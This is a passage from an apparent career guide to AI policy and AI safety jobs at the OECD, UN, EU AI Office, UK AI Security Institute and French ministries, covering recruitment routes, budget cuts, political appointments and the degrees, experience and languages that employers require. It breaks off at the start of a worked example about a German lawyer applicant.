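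Expert group members come from companies, universities, trade unions, civil society and governments. Membership isn't a job, and members normally stay with their own employers. They comment on drafts and meet the analysts who write them, which is a good way to become known to the division. Few beginners become members, but a junior researcher can help a member prepare comments.

Governments also pay for some junior posts at the OECD. In 2025 Germany advertised a two-year post, with a possible third year, in the secretariat that serves the OECD's Council (OECD's *Junior Policy Analyst*). Austria's finance ministry published a similar notice for a job supporting the OECD's representative to the UN. Neither post was in the AI division. Someone relying on this route has to wait until their government pays for an AI post, whereas the organisers of a fellowship that pays for an OECD placement can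 choose the subject.

### Four ways into the UN

Newcomers usually enter the UN through an examination for young professionals, a junior post that a government pays for, a consultancy or an internship.

| Route | Nationality | Usual length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young professionals examination | Only countries that the UN invites that year | Two years at first | UN |
| Junior professional officer | Usually the sponsoring country's own citizens | Two years, sometimes three | A government |
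| Consultancy | Normally any | Weeks to months | UN, often from donors' money |
| Internship | Normally any | Two to six months | Nobody, at the UN Secretariat |

The Young Professionals Programme examination exists to balance the nationalities of staff in the UN Secretariat, the central administration under the Secretary-General. Only citizens of countries with too few staff there, or none, can take part (United Nations, 2024). According to the Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *UN Young Professionals Programme 2025-26* (2025), 47 countries qualified for the round that closed to applications on 14 December 2025. These included the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Singapore, but not the UK, France, Canada, India or Kenya. Candidates also had to be 32 or younger and have a bachelor's degree.

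The exam subjects also change. In 2023 candidates could take economic affairs, or information systems and technology (United Nations' *2023 Young Professionals Programme (YPP)* (2023)). In 2025 the only subject was global communications, and successful candidates would mostly go to the department that handles the UN's public information (United Nations' *YPP Exam*). An American software engineer interested in AI could reasonably have applied in 2023 if the United States was on that year's list, but in 2025 she would have had to compete for a job as a communications officer.

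Candidates who pass join a list from which UN departments hire, but a place on it doesn't guarantee a job. According to Opportunities for Youth (2025), those hired get a two-year contract that may lead to a continuing one. They must accept a post anywhere the UN sends them.

Junior professional officers do not take the examination. One post for 2026 was in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) in New York, the Secretariat's main AI team. According to the United Nations' *JPO in Programme Management*, the job involved researching new technologies, drafting speeches and background papers for senior officials, and preparing meetings. Germany paid for the post, so candidates had to apply to an office of the German employment agency. They needed a master's degree and two years' work experience. A few governments, including the Netherlands, also pay for some candidates from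 poorer countries.

Suppose a German lawyer and a Kenyan lawyer, both 30 and equally qualified, wanted to work on AI at the UN in early 2026. The German had just had the chance to sit the examination and could ask her government to send her to ODET. The Kenyan could do neither. Unless another government sponsored him, his options were a consultancy, an internship or an ordinary vacancy, where he would compete with people who already had UN experience.

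A consultant might write a chapter of a report or assess one country's AI policy. Consultants aren't UN staff, get no UN pension or paid leave, and can normally work for the Secretariat for at most 24 months in any three years. Managers can hire consultants much faster than they can hire staff, and can do so for projects with only a few months of funding. A consultancy is therefore the easiest way for someone with a proven skill to get UN work on AI, though it offers little job security.

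Interns at the UN Secretariat are unpaid, so many people without savings cannot afford a few months in New York. UN Geneva's Graduate Study Programme, a two-week summer seminar, is a cheaper way to make contacts. Its 2026 topic was AI and emerging technologies, according to the United Nations Information Service in Geneva (2026). More than 3,500 young people from 120 countries have attended since it began. The seminar does not lead to a job, and two weeks gives participants little time to make an impression.

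### Who works on AI at the UN

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) started work on 1 January 2025, replacing the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who now heads it. It advises the UN's leaders on technology, coordinates other UN bodies and helps governments talk to each other. The Secretary-General asked for ten additional posts for the new office, from a director to an administrative assistant, including three for policy research or support. A budget committee advised against all ten, and the General Assembly's Fifth Committee, which decides on money, followed the advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. He again asked for more money for ODET in his first proposal for the 2026 budget (United Nations), but a cash crisis then forced him to rewrite it. The office's total headcount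 is unknown.

A post in an AI office may involve little AI policy. In March 2026 ODET advertised an entry-level staff post in New York that had more to do with budgets and progress reports than with dangerous models. The United Nations' *Associate Programme Management Officer* lists experience with multi-donor trust funds and knowledge of data analysis tools as requirements, and a year's probation for outside recruits. The German-funded post looks better for a newcomer who wants to write about policy.

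Senior people get more interesting work. In late 2025 ODET was recruiting a head for its AI Governance for Humanity Lab, a post two steps below the lowest grade of director (United Nations' *Programme Management Officer (Head of the AI Governance for Humanity Lab)*). The head would manage a team in Valencia, bring governments, companies and researchers together, and run training workshops, according to UN Channel. People from any member state can apply for ordinary vacancies, although the UN also has to consider geographical balance.

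The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation, have their own budgets and hire separately from the Secretariat. The ITU organises the annual AI for Good summit, and its work on technical standards suits engineers who are willing to spend a long time negotiating definitions. UNESCO, in Paris, deals more with ethics and law. Its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and its staff and consultants help governments judge whether they are ready to apply it. UNESCO is also about to lose funding, because the United States, which pays about 8% of its budget, is due to leave at the end of December 2026.

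Two UN research institutes work closer to AI risk. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research studies military AI, and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute has a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague, which has written guidance for police forces with Interpol. Both institutes depend largely on voluntary contributions, so a researcher's contract often lasts only as long as a donor's grant. But they hire for knowledge of a subject, so someone who has published on autonomous weapons may find it easier to get a job there than to enter through the examination. It is not known how many people at either institute work on AI.

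### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN's most selective role for AI experts is a seat on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats. Secretary-General António Guterres, who proposed the final 40 to the General Assembly, said the ITU, ODET and UNESCO had reviewed the candidates.

Nationality also counted. Guterres had to balance his nominees by region and gender, and most countries on his list had one nominee, while the United States and Germany had two each (IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*). An American computer scientist therefore probably faced stiffer competition than one from Latvia or Senegal. The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on 12 February 2026 for three-year terms. The United States had asked for a recorded vote (United Nations' *General Assembly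 Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*), and one objection was that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

The panel summarises existing research and doesn't test models itself. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will publish its first full one in 2027 (United Nations' *News and Resources*). ODET, a UN office, supports both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which all 193 member states have a seat. The panel needs people to collect studies, arrange meetings and prepare drafts, and those jobs are a more realistic aim for most people than a seat on the panel.

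Experts who weren't chosen for the panel can still contribute to its work. In September Guterres invited outsiders, including staff of AI companies and safety institutes, to take part, according to the Egyptian news site El-Balad. A researcher at the British institute might contribute evidence this way without leaving her job, though it's not clear who would pay for her time.

### The budget cuts of 2025 and 2026

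The UN's money comes mainly from contributions its member states owe, and some pay late or not at all. On 1 December 2025, members still owed $1.586 billion, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026, Reflecting Deep Cuts*. Free Malaysia Today's *UN approves sharp cuts in 2026 budget amid financial turmoil* (2025) put most of the blame on the United States. The shortage is made worse by a rule that the UN must credit unspent money to its members, even if it couldn't spend the money because they paid too late.

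In September 2025 Guterres proposed cutting the regular budget by 15.1% and the number of posts by 18.8% (IISD's *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative*). The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, only 7% less than in 2025, but the staff cuts were almost as deep as he had proposed. The UN abolished 2,900 positions at the turn of the year, and more than 1,000 people had already signed agreements to leave.

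Many of the abolished posts were already empty. In human rights work nearly all were, because the cash crisis had led the UN to freeze hiring (ISHR's *UN80 reform states endorse slashing of human rights budget*). If the same was true elsewhere, the cuts fell heavily on vacancies that outsiders might have filled. Staff who lose their posts also apply for the ones that remain, and they already know the rules, the databases and often the hiring manager. It is not known how many of the 2,900 posts dealt with technology.

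The UN was still hiring for AI work after the cuts took effect, as ODET's March vacancy shows. But further cuts are likely, since the United States wants "ambitious and tangible" reform proposals for the 2027 and 2028 budgets. Other UN agencies' budgets are also falling, according to Devex's *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*. Consultancies and posts funded by individual governments will probably become more important, since neither needs a permanent place in the budget. That would make nationality matter more, because rich countries pay for most junior officers.

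### An international AI agency as a future employer

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed a new international body for the most advanced AI. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they and 20 other leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

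Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). An AI agency with similar powers would need people who can test models, examine companies' records and write standards. The UK institute and the EU AI Office want the same people. The agency would struggle to attract them if it used the UN's common pay system, because the UN aims to pay its professional staff about 15% more than comparable American federal officials. That is generous for a policy analyst but far less than an AI company would offer.

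So far there is only a proposal. The leaders didn't create an agency, define the thresholds or commit anyone to a testing regime, and the United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Some news reports mention 22 states, but the signatories come from 20 countries, because two of them are Finnish and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

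The founders also haven't settled where the agency would belong. *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* (DCNews, drawing on Politico) reports that Stubb prefers a body within the UN but wants to keep other options open, so that nobody rejects it merely because it is a UN body. Støre hopes that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency will take up the idea. The choice would affect jobs, because a UN agency would normally recruit from every member state, while a body set up by the G7 could restrict posts to its members' citizens, as the OECD does. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reported in August that China plans a separate set of institutions.

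Guterres backed the Finnish and Norwegian call. At a summit in Barbados in November, he also asked member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push. International bodies can take years to set up. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, even though he led one of the two nuclear superpowers. Someone looking for a job in 2027 would therefore do better to apply to the OECD.

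## Do political appointments bring in AI expertise faster than career recruitment?

Ministers and commissioners can also appoint experts directly, without inviting applications. In Britain, direct appointments have filled several of the most senior AI posts within weeks. But each appointment brings in only one person, and most of the people appointed this way knew more about business or politics than about machine learning. AISI recruited its researchers through other fast routes.

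### What British ministers can decide alone

A minister needs only the prime minister's approval to hire a special adviser. The job ends when the minister leaves that office, or the day after the next general election if that comes sooner. Special advisers can't approve spending or manage ordinary civil servants. An adviser who thought AISI needed ten more testers could press the minister for them but couldn't hire them. In recent years the government has had between 100 and 150 special advisers to cover every subject from health to farming. AISI employs roughly as many people on technical work alone.

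Ministers usually appoint expert advisers and taskforce chairs directly, for a limited task. The work is often part-time and unpaid, and the appointee keeps another job. The Commissioner for Public Appointments, who oversees how ministers choose the boards of public bodies, has no power over these appointments, so the department checks for conflicts of interest. Ministers must still respect equality law. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the health secretary had failed to do so in deciding how to fill two senior posts during the pandemic.

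The Treasury's AI champions for financial services are a recent example. Eastern Eye's *From Amazon to Lloyds, Dr Rohit Dhawan takes on a bigger role* reports that the Treasury appointed Dhawan, who runs AI at Lloyds Banking Group, and Harriet Rees of Starling Bank in January 2026, and later extended their terms to July 2027. The Treasury gets advice from people who introduce AI into banks for a living, and in return bank executives help shape recommendations on how the government should regulate AI in banking. The champions mostly promote the use of AI, so little of their work is on AI risk policy.

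Prime ministers can also give an expert a seat in the House of Lords and make them a minister. Patrick Vallance became science minister this way in 2024, after five years as the government's chief scientific adviser.

### Private offices in Brussels and Paris

Each EU commissioner personally chooses the few policy advisers in their private office, which must include several nationalities. Many are permanent officials who return to their old departments afterwards, and the others have temporary contracts that in practice end with the commissioner's term. A new commissioner fills the office within weeks, but may have only one adviser who follows AI, probably alongside other subjects.

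Commissioners can also ask for special advisers, who, unlike British ones, keep their outside jobs and have no party role. The Commission appoints them for up to two years at a time, pays some of them, and publishes their declarations of interests. In 2018 Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, chose three professors to advise her on digital markets, and they published their report a year later. One of them, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a data scientist at Imperial College London, could advise the Commission without moving to Brussels, and Alessandro Abate may be doing the same now at the AI Office. The professors' report was about competition, however, and the Commission doesn't seem to have used this route much for AI risk.

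In France, ministers choose their own office staff, and the official journal publishes the names. If a recruit has worked in the private sector in the previous three years, an independent transparency authority must examine the move before the minister can appoint them. In Britain, the government does this check itself.

French ministerial advisers lose their posts when their minister leaves. The government fell in December 2024 and again in September 2025, so an AI adviser who joined a ministry in autumn 2024 could have lost the job twice in about a year, unless the next minister kept them on. Clara Chappaz, who ran the government's start-up agency before becoming junior minister for AI in September 2024, left office in October 2025. President Macron has also appointed envoys for single tasks, such as Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive who was his envoy for the February 2025 AI summit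 in Paris.

| Appointment | Who chooses | Main check | Is the pay public? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK special adviser | Minister, with the prime minister's approval | Code of conduct | Bands, for the better paid | With the minister, or at a general election |
| UK direct ministerial appointment | Minister | The department's own checks | Varies; often unpaid | On a set date or when the task is done |
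| EU private office | Commissioner | Staff rules and mix of nationalities | Pay scales only | With the commissioner |
| EU special adviser | Commission, at a commissioner's request | Published declaration of interests | Varies; often unpaid | After at most two years, renewable |
| French ministerial office | Minister | Transparency authority, for recruits from business | Totals for each ministry | With the minister |

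### Hogarth, Clifford and Leung

Ian Hogarth co-founded the concert website Songkick and then invested in AI start-ups. In April 2023 he wrote an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards very powerful AI. That same month the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made Hogarth its chair, reporting directly to Sunak. It is not known whether Sunak considered anyone else. Hogarth's investments were an obvious conflict of interest, and the government had to settle it with him privately because no independent body examines such appointments.

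The taskforce recruited experienced researchers from AI companies within three months, which gives some support to the decision to appoint its chair quickly. Sunak wanted results before the Bletchley summit in November, and an open competition for the chair, followed by a notice period, could have taken most of that time. But the taskforce also had £100 million and the prime minister's attention, so another chair might have done as well.

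Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First, has advised prime ministers from both main parties. He was Sunak's representative in the preparations for Bletchley. In July 2024 the new Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked him for a plan to make better use of AI. Less than six months later he delivered the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which had 50 recommendations. Most were about computing power and the use of AI in public services, but one was to keep supporting and expanding what is now AISI. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made him his adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025. Clifford left that summer for family reasons, so officials had to carry out most of the plan without him. He later took the job at Anthropic that led him to resign from ARIA.

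Jade Leung succeeded him as prime minister's adviser in August 2025 while remaining AISI's chief technology officer. Her appointment therefore brought no new expertise into government, but it gave the prime minister direct access to someone AISI had already recruited, and it divided her time between two jobs. As adviser she worked on public services, national security and economic growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also credits her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas the government favours for data centres.

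The Cabinet Office described both of her jobs as full-time. Holding both let her take AISI's findings to the prime minister without going through several layers of officials. It also meant that she had an interest in AISI's budget and reputation while advising him on AI policy. No evidence has emerged that this distorted her advice.

### Who holds these posts now

Hogarth was still AISI's chair in summer 2026. Leung, now its vice-chair, is also security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office gave no date for naming her successor as the prime minister's adviser.

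Three people lead the AI Taskforce. Vallance chairs it and reports to Burnham, according to the UK government. Narayan, who now attends Cabinet, is the minister in charge, and Ollie Ilott runs it as its senior official. The taskforce itself reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and head of the civil service. Of the three, only Ilott is a career official in the usual sense. If he and Vallance disagreed about priorities, Ilott would have to persuade Narayan or Romeo, while Vallance could go straight to Burnham.

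Henry de Zoete, a director of AISI since August, has used almost every route into government. He was a special adviser to Michael Gove, the education secretary, from 2010 to 2013, and then digital director of Vote Leave, the main campaign to leave the EU, according to Trendall. From 2020 he sat on the Cabinet Office's board as an outside member. As Sunak's AI adviser, he led work on the Bletchley summit and was one of Britain's two chief negotiators for the next summit, in Seoul, according to the Oxford Martin School. In March 2026, after a period at Oxford, he took a part-time civil service post at DSIT under a Labour government.

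### The 2024 dispute over appointments by exception

Soon after Labour took office in July 2024, DSIT made Emily Middleton a director general, one grade below the head of a department, to plan a new digital centre for government. She had been a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, which had lent her to Peter Kyle's office while Labour was in opposition. The loan was a donation in kind worth more than £60,000. The Treasury made Ian Corfield, a businessman and donor to Labour politicians, a director responsible for investment. A former employee of Labour Together, a think tank close to the party, became a deputy director in the Cabinet Office. The Conservatives called these appointments cronyism, and ministers replied that they needed expertise quickly.

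All three were appointed by exception, without a competition, so nobody could tell whether they were the best candidates. They had the ordinary powers of civil servants, including control of staff and budgets, which the law denies to special advisers, but they also had to be politically impartial. Critics doubted that people with such close ties to the governing party would be impartial.

Corfield soon gave up his civil service post and became an unpaid adviser to ministers. The Treasury no longer had a party donor on its civil service staff, but his new type of appointment had fewer independent checks.

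The Civil Service Commission's review found little wrong, but it covered only the exceptions that departments had approved on their own authority. It therefore excluded appointments at director level or above, including Middleton's and Corfield's, which had attracted the most criticism. It could cover more junior appointments, such as the deputy director's.

The review didn't change the law or remove the exceptions, and departments were slow to carry out its recommendations. The Civil Service Commission even raised DSIT's limit on exceptions to help AISI recruit, although DSIT was the department at the centre of the row.

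Middleton's appointment produced quick results. The government published its plan for the digital centre in January 2025 and enlarged the Government Digital Service that year. However, Burnham broke up her department about 18 months after the plan came out.

### Speed, access and continuity in practice

Ministerial appointments save the most time when the right person works outside government. Sunak found a chair for the taskforce in about two months, whereas the EU AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head for a year and a half, and the post then went to a career official. Career recruitment can also be quick if a suitable candidate is already on the staff. The Commission filled most of the AI Office's other senior posts immediately, and GCHQ lent Adam Beaumont to AISI when Ilott was promoted.

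The speed of a direct appointment depends on how quickly the minister wants to make it. Starmer replaced Clifford within weeks, but no successor was named when Leung's departure was announced, although her post could be filled without a competition.

The appointees' backgrounds also limit what political appointments can do. Hogarth, Clifford and de Zoete have all founded companies, and de Zoete's helped households switch energy supplier. Such people can raise money, persuade researchers to join and get decisions out of ministers, all of which a new institute needs, but they don't test models' safeguards themselves. To hire people who do, AISI relied on fixed-term appointments by exception and open competitions, neither of which requires a link to a politician. AISI's fast appointments were therefore rarely political.

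Supporters of expert advisers also argue that they bring technical advice directly to leaders. Burnham's first months as prime minister are a fair test. When he took office in July 2026, he had Leung as his adviser and put the AI Taskforce in his own office. Yet The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that the Financial Times described AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for him at that point. By the start of December he had promised to take personal charge of Britain's defence against AI risks. Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, attributed the change to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI's directors.

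Outsiders can't know what Leung told Burnham in private, and she may have made him more receptive. But if Ough is right, an incident and an official letter had more influence than a personal adviser. De Zoete, a former political adviser, and Burnikell, a career official, both signed that letter. Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind during the same days, so company leaders can reach a prime minister without holding an official post.

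Critics of political appointments say that knowledge is lost when the politician leaves office. This happened with De Zoete, the prime minister's AI adviser, who lost his post at the election about two months after the Seoul summit he had helped to negotiate. But Hogarth, whose chairmanship wasn't tied to Sunak's time in office, has served under three prime ministers, while AISI has had three directors in the same period. An outsider with a part-time role and another income may therefore stay longer than the full-time official below him, though he knows less about the daily work.

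Nate Burnikell has provided more useful continuity. He has been at AISI since the 2023 taskforce, so he can remember why it chose its early tests. Leung knew the technical work comparably well, but she held two posts, so when she left, the prime minister lost his AI adviser and AISI lost its chief technology officer on the same day.

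## Which degrees, experience and languages do employers ask for?

Ministers could appoint people like Hogarth and de Zoete without checking them against set criteria. Almost everyone else has to meet published requirements, which vary considerably. The OECD, for example, requires junior AI analysts to have a postgraduate degree, while AISI doesn't mention degrees in its job notices for research scientists.

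The table covers seven posts. Two are at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research scientist job advertised under open competition and the *Strategy Associate* job from August 2026. The AI Office requirements come from the European Commission and from the general rules for contract agents in EPSO's *Call for Expression of Interest for Contract Staff* (2026). The last two posts are the OECD analyst job of 2025 and a German-funded post in ODET, the UN's digital technologies office, described in the United Nations' *JPO in Programme Management (Digital Cooperation & Technology)* (2026). On the European scale of language ability, which runs from A1 to C2, a C1 speaker is advanced and a B2 speaker can follow and join most discussions at work.

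| Post | Compulsory degree | Compulsory experience | Compulsory languages | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI research scientist | None named | Original research in machine learning or a related field, with publications or similar evidence | None named | AI safety research, mentoring, open-source code |
| AISI strategy associate | None named | Strategy consultancy, or an organisation's central strategy team | None named | Knowledge of advanced AI or its governance |
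| AI Office technology specialist | Three years at university | Skills in one of ten specialisms, or a useful mix | One EU language at C1; English, French or German at B2 | EU policy, enforcement, law |
| AI Office legal officer | Law degree | Two years with a master's, three with a bachelor's | Same | Data protection, cybersecurity or other relevant law |
| AI Office operations specialist | Three years at university | Coordinating operations or projects; no minimum length | Same | Work for a regulator or the EU, some knowledge of AI |
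| OECD junior AI analyst | Postgraduate degree, for example in law, economics or computer science | Two years of policy analysis, with in-depth knowledge of AI regulation | Fluent English or French, and some of the other | None listed |
| UN junior professional | Master's in one of several subjects | Two years in international relations, public diplomacy or public relations | Fluent English | Work on digital technology, another UN language |

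Some requirements are more flexible than others. A lawyer six months short of the AI Office's minimum experience was ineligible, however good the rest of the application. Technology specialists applying under the same call only had to recognise themselves in one of ten descriptions. The AI Security Institute went further in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a June 2026 notice for a team that studies whether models hide their behaviour from testers. It encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they met the criteria.

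### Research output instead of a degree

The AI Security Institute (AISI) judges researchers largely on finished work. In the open competition, applicants could show research excellence with peer-reviewed papers, technical reports or something equivalent, and in the June notice blog posts also counted. For *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a post modelling how people might lose control of AI agents, AISI wanted published research or "substantial written analysis". Someone with only a bachelor's degree could therefore apply if they had published a careful study of how models cheat on tests, but a doctorate without any finished work probably isn't enough.

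Doctorates still matter at AISI. Most people write their first papers during a PhD, so a rule about research output favours people who have done one. Training programmes are another way to produce research, and AISI counts experience on the MATS Program as a "useful signal" but not a requirement.

In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute requires a PhD or equivalent professional experience for a research post on language models and computer vision, but it let applicants for its cyber security jobs have a certificate instead of a degree.

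International organisations are strictest about degrees. Germany recruits its junior UN staff through BFIO, an office of the federal employment agency. BFIO warns applicants in its *Wichtige Hinweise und Tipps zur Bewerbung für das Junior Professional Officer Programm* (2026) that a bachelor's degree isn't enough. A master's degree is weak evidence that someone can analyse AI policy, but it is easy to check when applicants come from dozens of education systems.

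The EU requires less. A technology specialist at the AI Office needs only three years of university study, and a paralegal only a post-secondary diploma and two years of relevant work. According to EPSO (2026), candidates in the graduate competition had until 30 September to obtain a degree, more than six months after applications closed. Contract agents must have theirs when they register, so a final-year student could enter the graduate competition, which is harder, but could not yet register as a contract agent.

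### What counts as relevant experience

The AI Security Institute's three recent notices for strategy staff ask for quite different backgrounds. The associate job requires experience in consultancy or a central strategy team. The *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* notice, for a job running research projects on AI's effects on society, says the institute is "not looking for a particular CV". Applicants must be able to follow academic research and want to reduce the risks of AI. One of the three written questions is which societal risk the team should prioritise, so preparation could make up for a thin CV. The adviser and associate jobs both pay up to £52,090. The more senior *Strategy Lead* job requires a deep understanding of how Whitehall works, and experience in a minister's private office is an advantage. A management consultant could reasonably apply to be an associate but would struggle to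 become the lead without first working in government.

None of these three jobs requires a background in AI. The AI safety courses that some people spend months on to prepare for such jobs should still help in interviews, but they can't replace experience of running a project or advising senior people. Applicants for the associate job can also offer evidence that they learn technical subjects quickly.

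Lawyers at the AI Office need two or three years of experience in EU digital law, competition law or product safety law, including hands-on work on compliance, audits or investigations. Working at a regulator and advising companies count equally. A lawyer who helped a company through a cartel investigation would qualify, while one who only negotiated contracts for technology companies probably wouldn't. Applicants must also know the AI Act and the legal problems that AI raises.

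The UN's ODET post requires experience that has little to do with AI, even though the office supports the UN's scientific panel on AI. Someone with two years in a museum's press office meets the minimum more clearly than a data protection lawyer does. But the UN calls experience of digital technology "highly desirable", so a candidate who meets the minimum and also has that experience would probably be chosen.

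### Which languages count

EU institutions require two EU languages, but the rules differ by type of post. Contract agents need one language at C1 and a different second language, which must be English, French or German. An Irish citizen with native English and Irish at B2, but no French or German, can't register as a contract agent. If she improved her Irish to C1 she could, because English would then count as her second language. The graduate competition for permanent officials accepts any two of the 24 official languages, so her current languages meet its rule. A native speaker of Polish or Italian with good English meets both rules. The EU citizens most likely to fall short are therefore native English speakers who never learned another EU language well.

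The OECD is more lenient. Applicants fluent in English need some French and must commit to reaching a good working level, and the 2025 notice sets no test score. For the UN's ODET post, fluent English is enough, though another of the six official UN languages is an advantage. Austria requires fluency in English and another UN language for the UN posts it funds, according to UNDP's *Austria*. German isn't an official UN language, so an Austrian who speaks only German and English can't get one of these posts. A German with the same languages can apply to Germany's scheme, where another UN language is only a preference.

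AISI sets no language requirement, though everyone there needs good written English.

### Do particular universities matter?

No employer in the table names a preferred university. AISI comes closest, claiming in its June notice that its staff include alumni of "top universities", but it doesn't say which universities or how many.

People who want to work in Brussels are often advised to attend the College of Europe, which offers one-year master's degrees in Bruges and near Warsaw. It has a long record of sending people into the EU institutions, and its former students include Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president who wants a new international AI body. Sciences Po has a similar reputation in French government, and President Macron studied there. For AI risk posts, the advice to attend such schools rests on reputation. A few famous alumni don't show an ordinary student's chances, and a high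 share of graduates in public jobs would have the same weakness as Talos's 70%, because these schools are also selective. It would be more useful to know how many of a school's graduates applied to the AI Office and how many got in, compared with equally qualified applicants from elsewhere.

A famous school can't help directly in the EU's graduate competition, because EPSO ranks candidates by their test scores. Verbal reasoning counts for 35% of the final score, knowledge of the EU and digital skills for 25% each, and an essay for 15%. A year at the College of Europe in Bruges might improve the knowledge and essay scores, which together make up 40%. But EPSO publishes the sources for the knowledge test and the documents for the essay beforehand, so anyone can study them at home. It will mark the essays of only the roughly 2,235 candidates who did best on the other tests.

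A school's name may matter more for the AI Office's contract posts, and in interviews at an MEP's office or a think tank, because recruiters may recognise the course or know a former student and favour the applicant. This is a reasonable guess, but it has not been established.

According to staff biographies, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield went from Oxford to AISI, and Jan Brauner and Alessandro Abate went from Oxford to the AI Office. But the institutions wanted these professors and researchers for their scientific work, so their moves are not evidence that a master's at the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the effects of the internet on society, leads to a policy job. The same caution applies to the Hertie School in Berlin, which teaches public policy and data science and is well regarded in German government. Virkkunen said only that most of the AI Safety unit's staff have technical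 backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, which suggests that the subject of a degree matters more there than where someone studied.

Brexit has put recent British degrees at a practical disadvantage in applications to the EU institutions. According to the European Commission's *Do you accept my qualification/diploma issued in non-EU countries?*, the institutions accept British degrees awarded up to the end of 2020 without further checks. Applicants who rely on a later one to qualify need recognition from NARIC, a network of national centres that assess foreign qualifications. Someone with a three-year EU bachelor's degree already meets the minimum for a technology specialist, so they don't need recognition for a recent Oxford master's. A lawyer who relies on a recent British master's to apply with two years' experience instead of three does need it.

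Several universities now offer master's degrees in the ethics or governance of AI, such as the University of Cambridge's part-time course in AI ethics and society. These can teach the knowledge of AI regulation that the OECD and the AI Office's legal team require, but they are too new to have many senior graduates, and they don't count as work experience. The AI Office accepts a master's in law from legal officers, but a course outside a law faculty probably wouldn't count as one. A one-year master's in law doesn't get a lawyer with a bachelor's degree into the Office any sooner, because she needs two years of work experience with it and three without it. If she skips the master's, she earns a salary for all three years. A master's is worth the cost mainly for people who want to work at the OECD or the UN, where the jobs in the table normally require one.

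### Three applicants

Suppose three people look at these jobs. The first is an Indian machine learning engineer with a master's degree who has lived in London for three years. She fine-tunes language models for a bank, publishes her own tests of them online, and has a visa tied to her employer. The second is a German lawyer who speaks good English, has passed both state examinations, has studied the AI Act, and has spent two years at a firm defending companies in competition investigations. The third is an American with a master's in public policy, two years at a Washington think tank analysing AI laws, and some French.

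| Post | Indian engineer | German lawyer | American analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI research scientist | Yes, if AISI sponsors a visa | No: no research in machine learning | No: no research in machine learning |
| AISI strategy associate | No: visa and experience | No: nationality and experience | No: nationality, probably experience |
| AI Office technology specialist | No: citizenship | No: no technical skills | No: citizenship |
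| AI Office legal officer | No: citizenship | Yes | No: citizenship |
| AI Office operations specialist | No: citizenship | Possibly, if she has coordinated cases | No: citizenship |
| OECD junior AI analyst | No: no policy analysis or French | Unlikely: no policy analysis | Yes |
| UN junior professional, ODET | No: citizenship | Doubtful: type of experience | No: citizenship |

#### The Indian engineer

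The Indian engineer's visa matters more than her nationality. India is in the Commonwealth, so she meets the civil service nationality rules as long as she has the right to work in Britain. But her visa only lets her work for her current employer, and AISI would not sponsor visas in the open competition or for the strategy associate job. The June vacancy was open to any nationality, and AISI can sponsor visas for most technical posts. AISI expected to fill the vacancy at level 4, with a salary of £85,000 to £95,000, and wanted visible work such as her online tests.

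Security vetting is harder to predict. In its March risk modelling notice, AISI said that Security Check clearance usually requires two years' residence and Developed Vetting about five. AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a notice for a post testing biological AI models, gave five and about ten years respectively, and required both clearances. After three years in London, the engineer might meet the Security Check residence requirement in the first notice but not the second. AISI also asks applicants for the biology post whether they are citizens of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which share intelligence closely, but doesn't explain how it uses the answer.

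She meets the nationality requirement for the OECD job because India is a member of GPAI, but her two years of fine-tuning models aren't policy analysis experience. She would be a much stronger candidate after a year or two in an AI policy job.

#### The German lawyer

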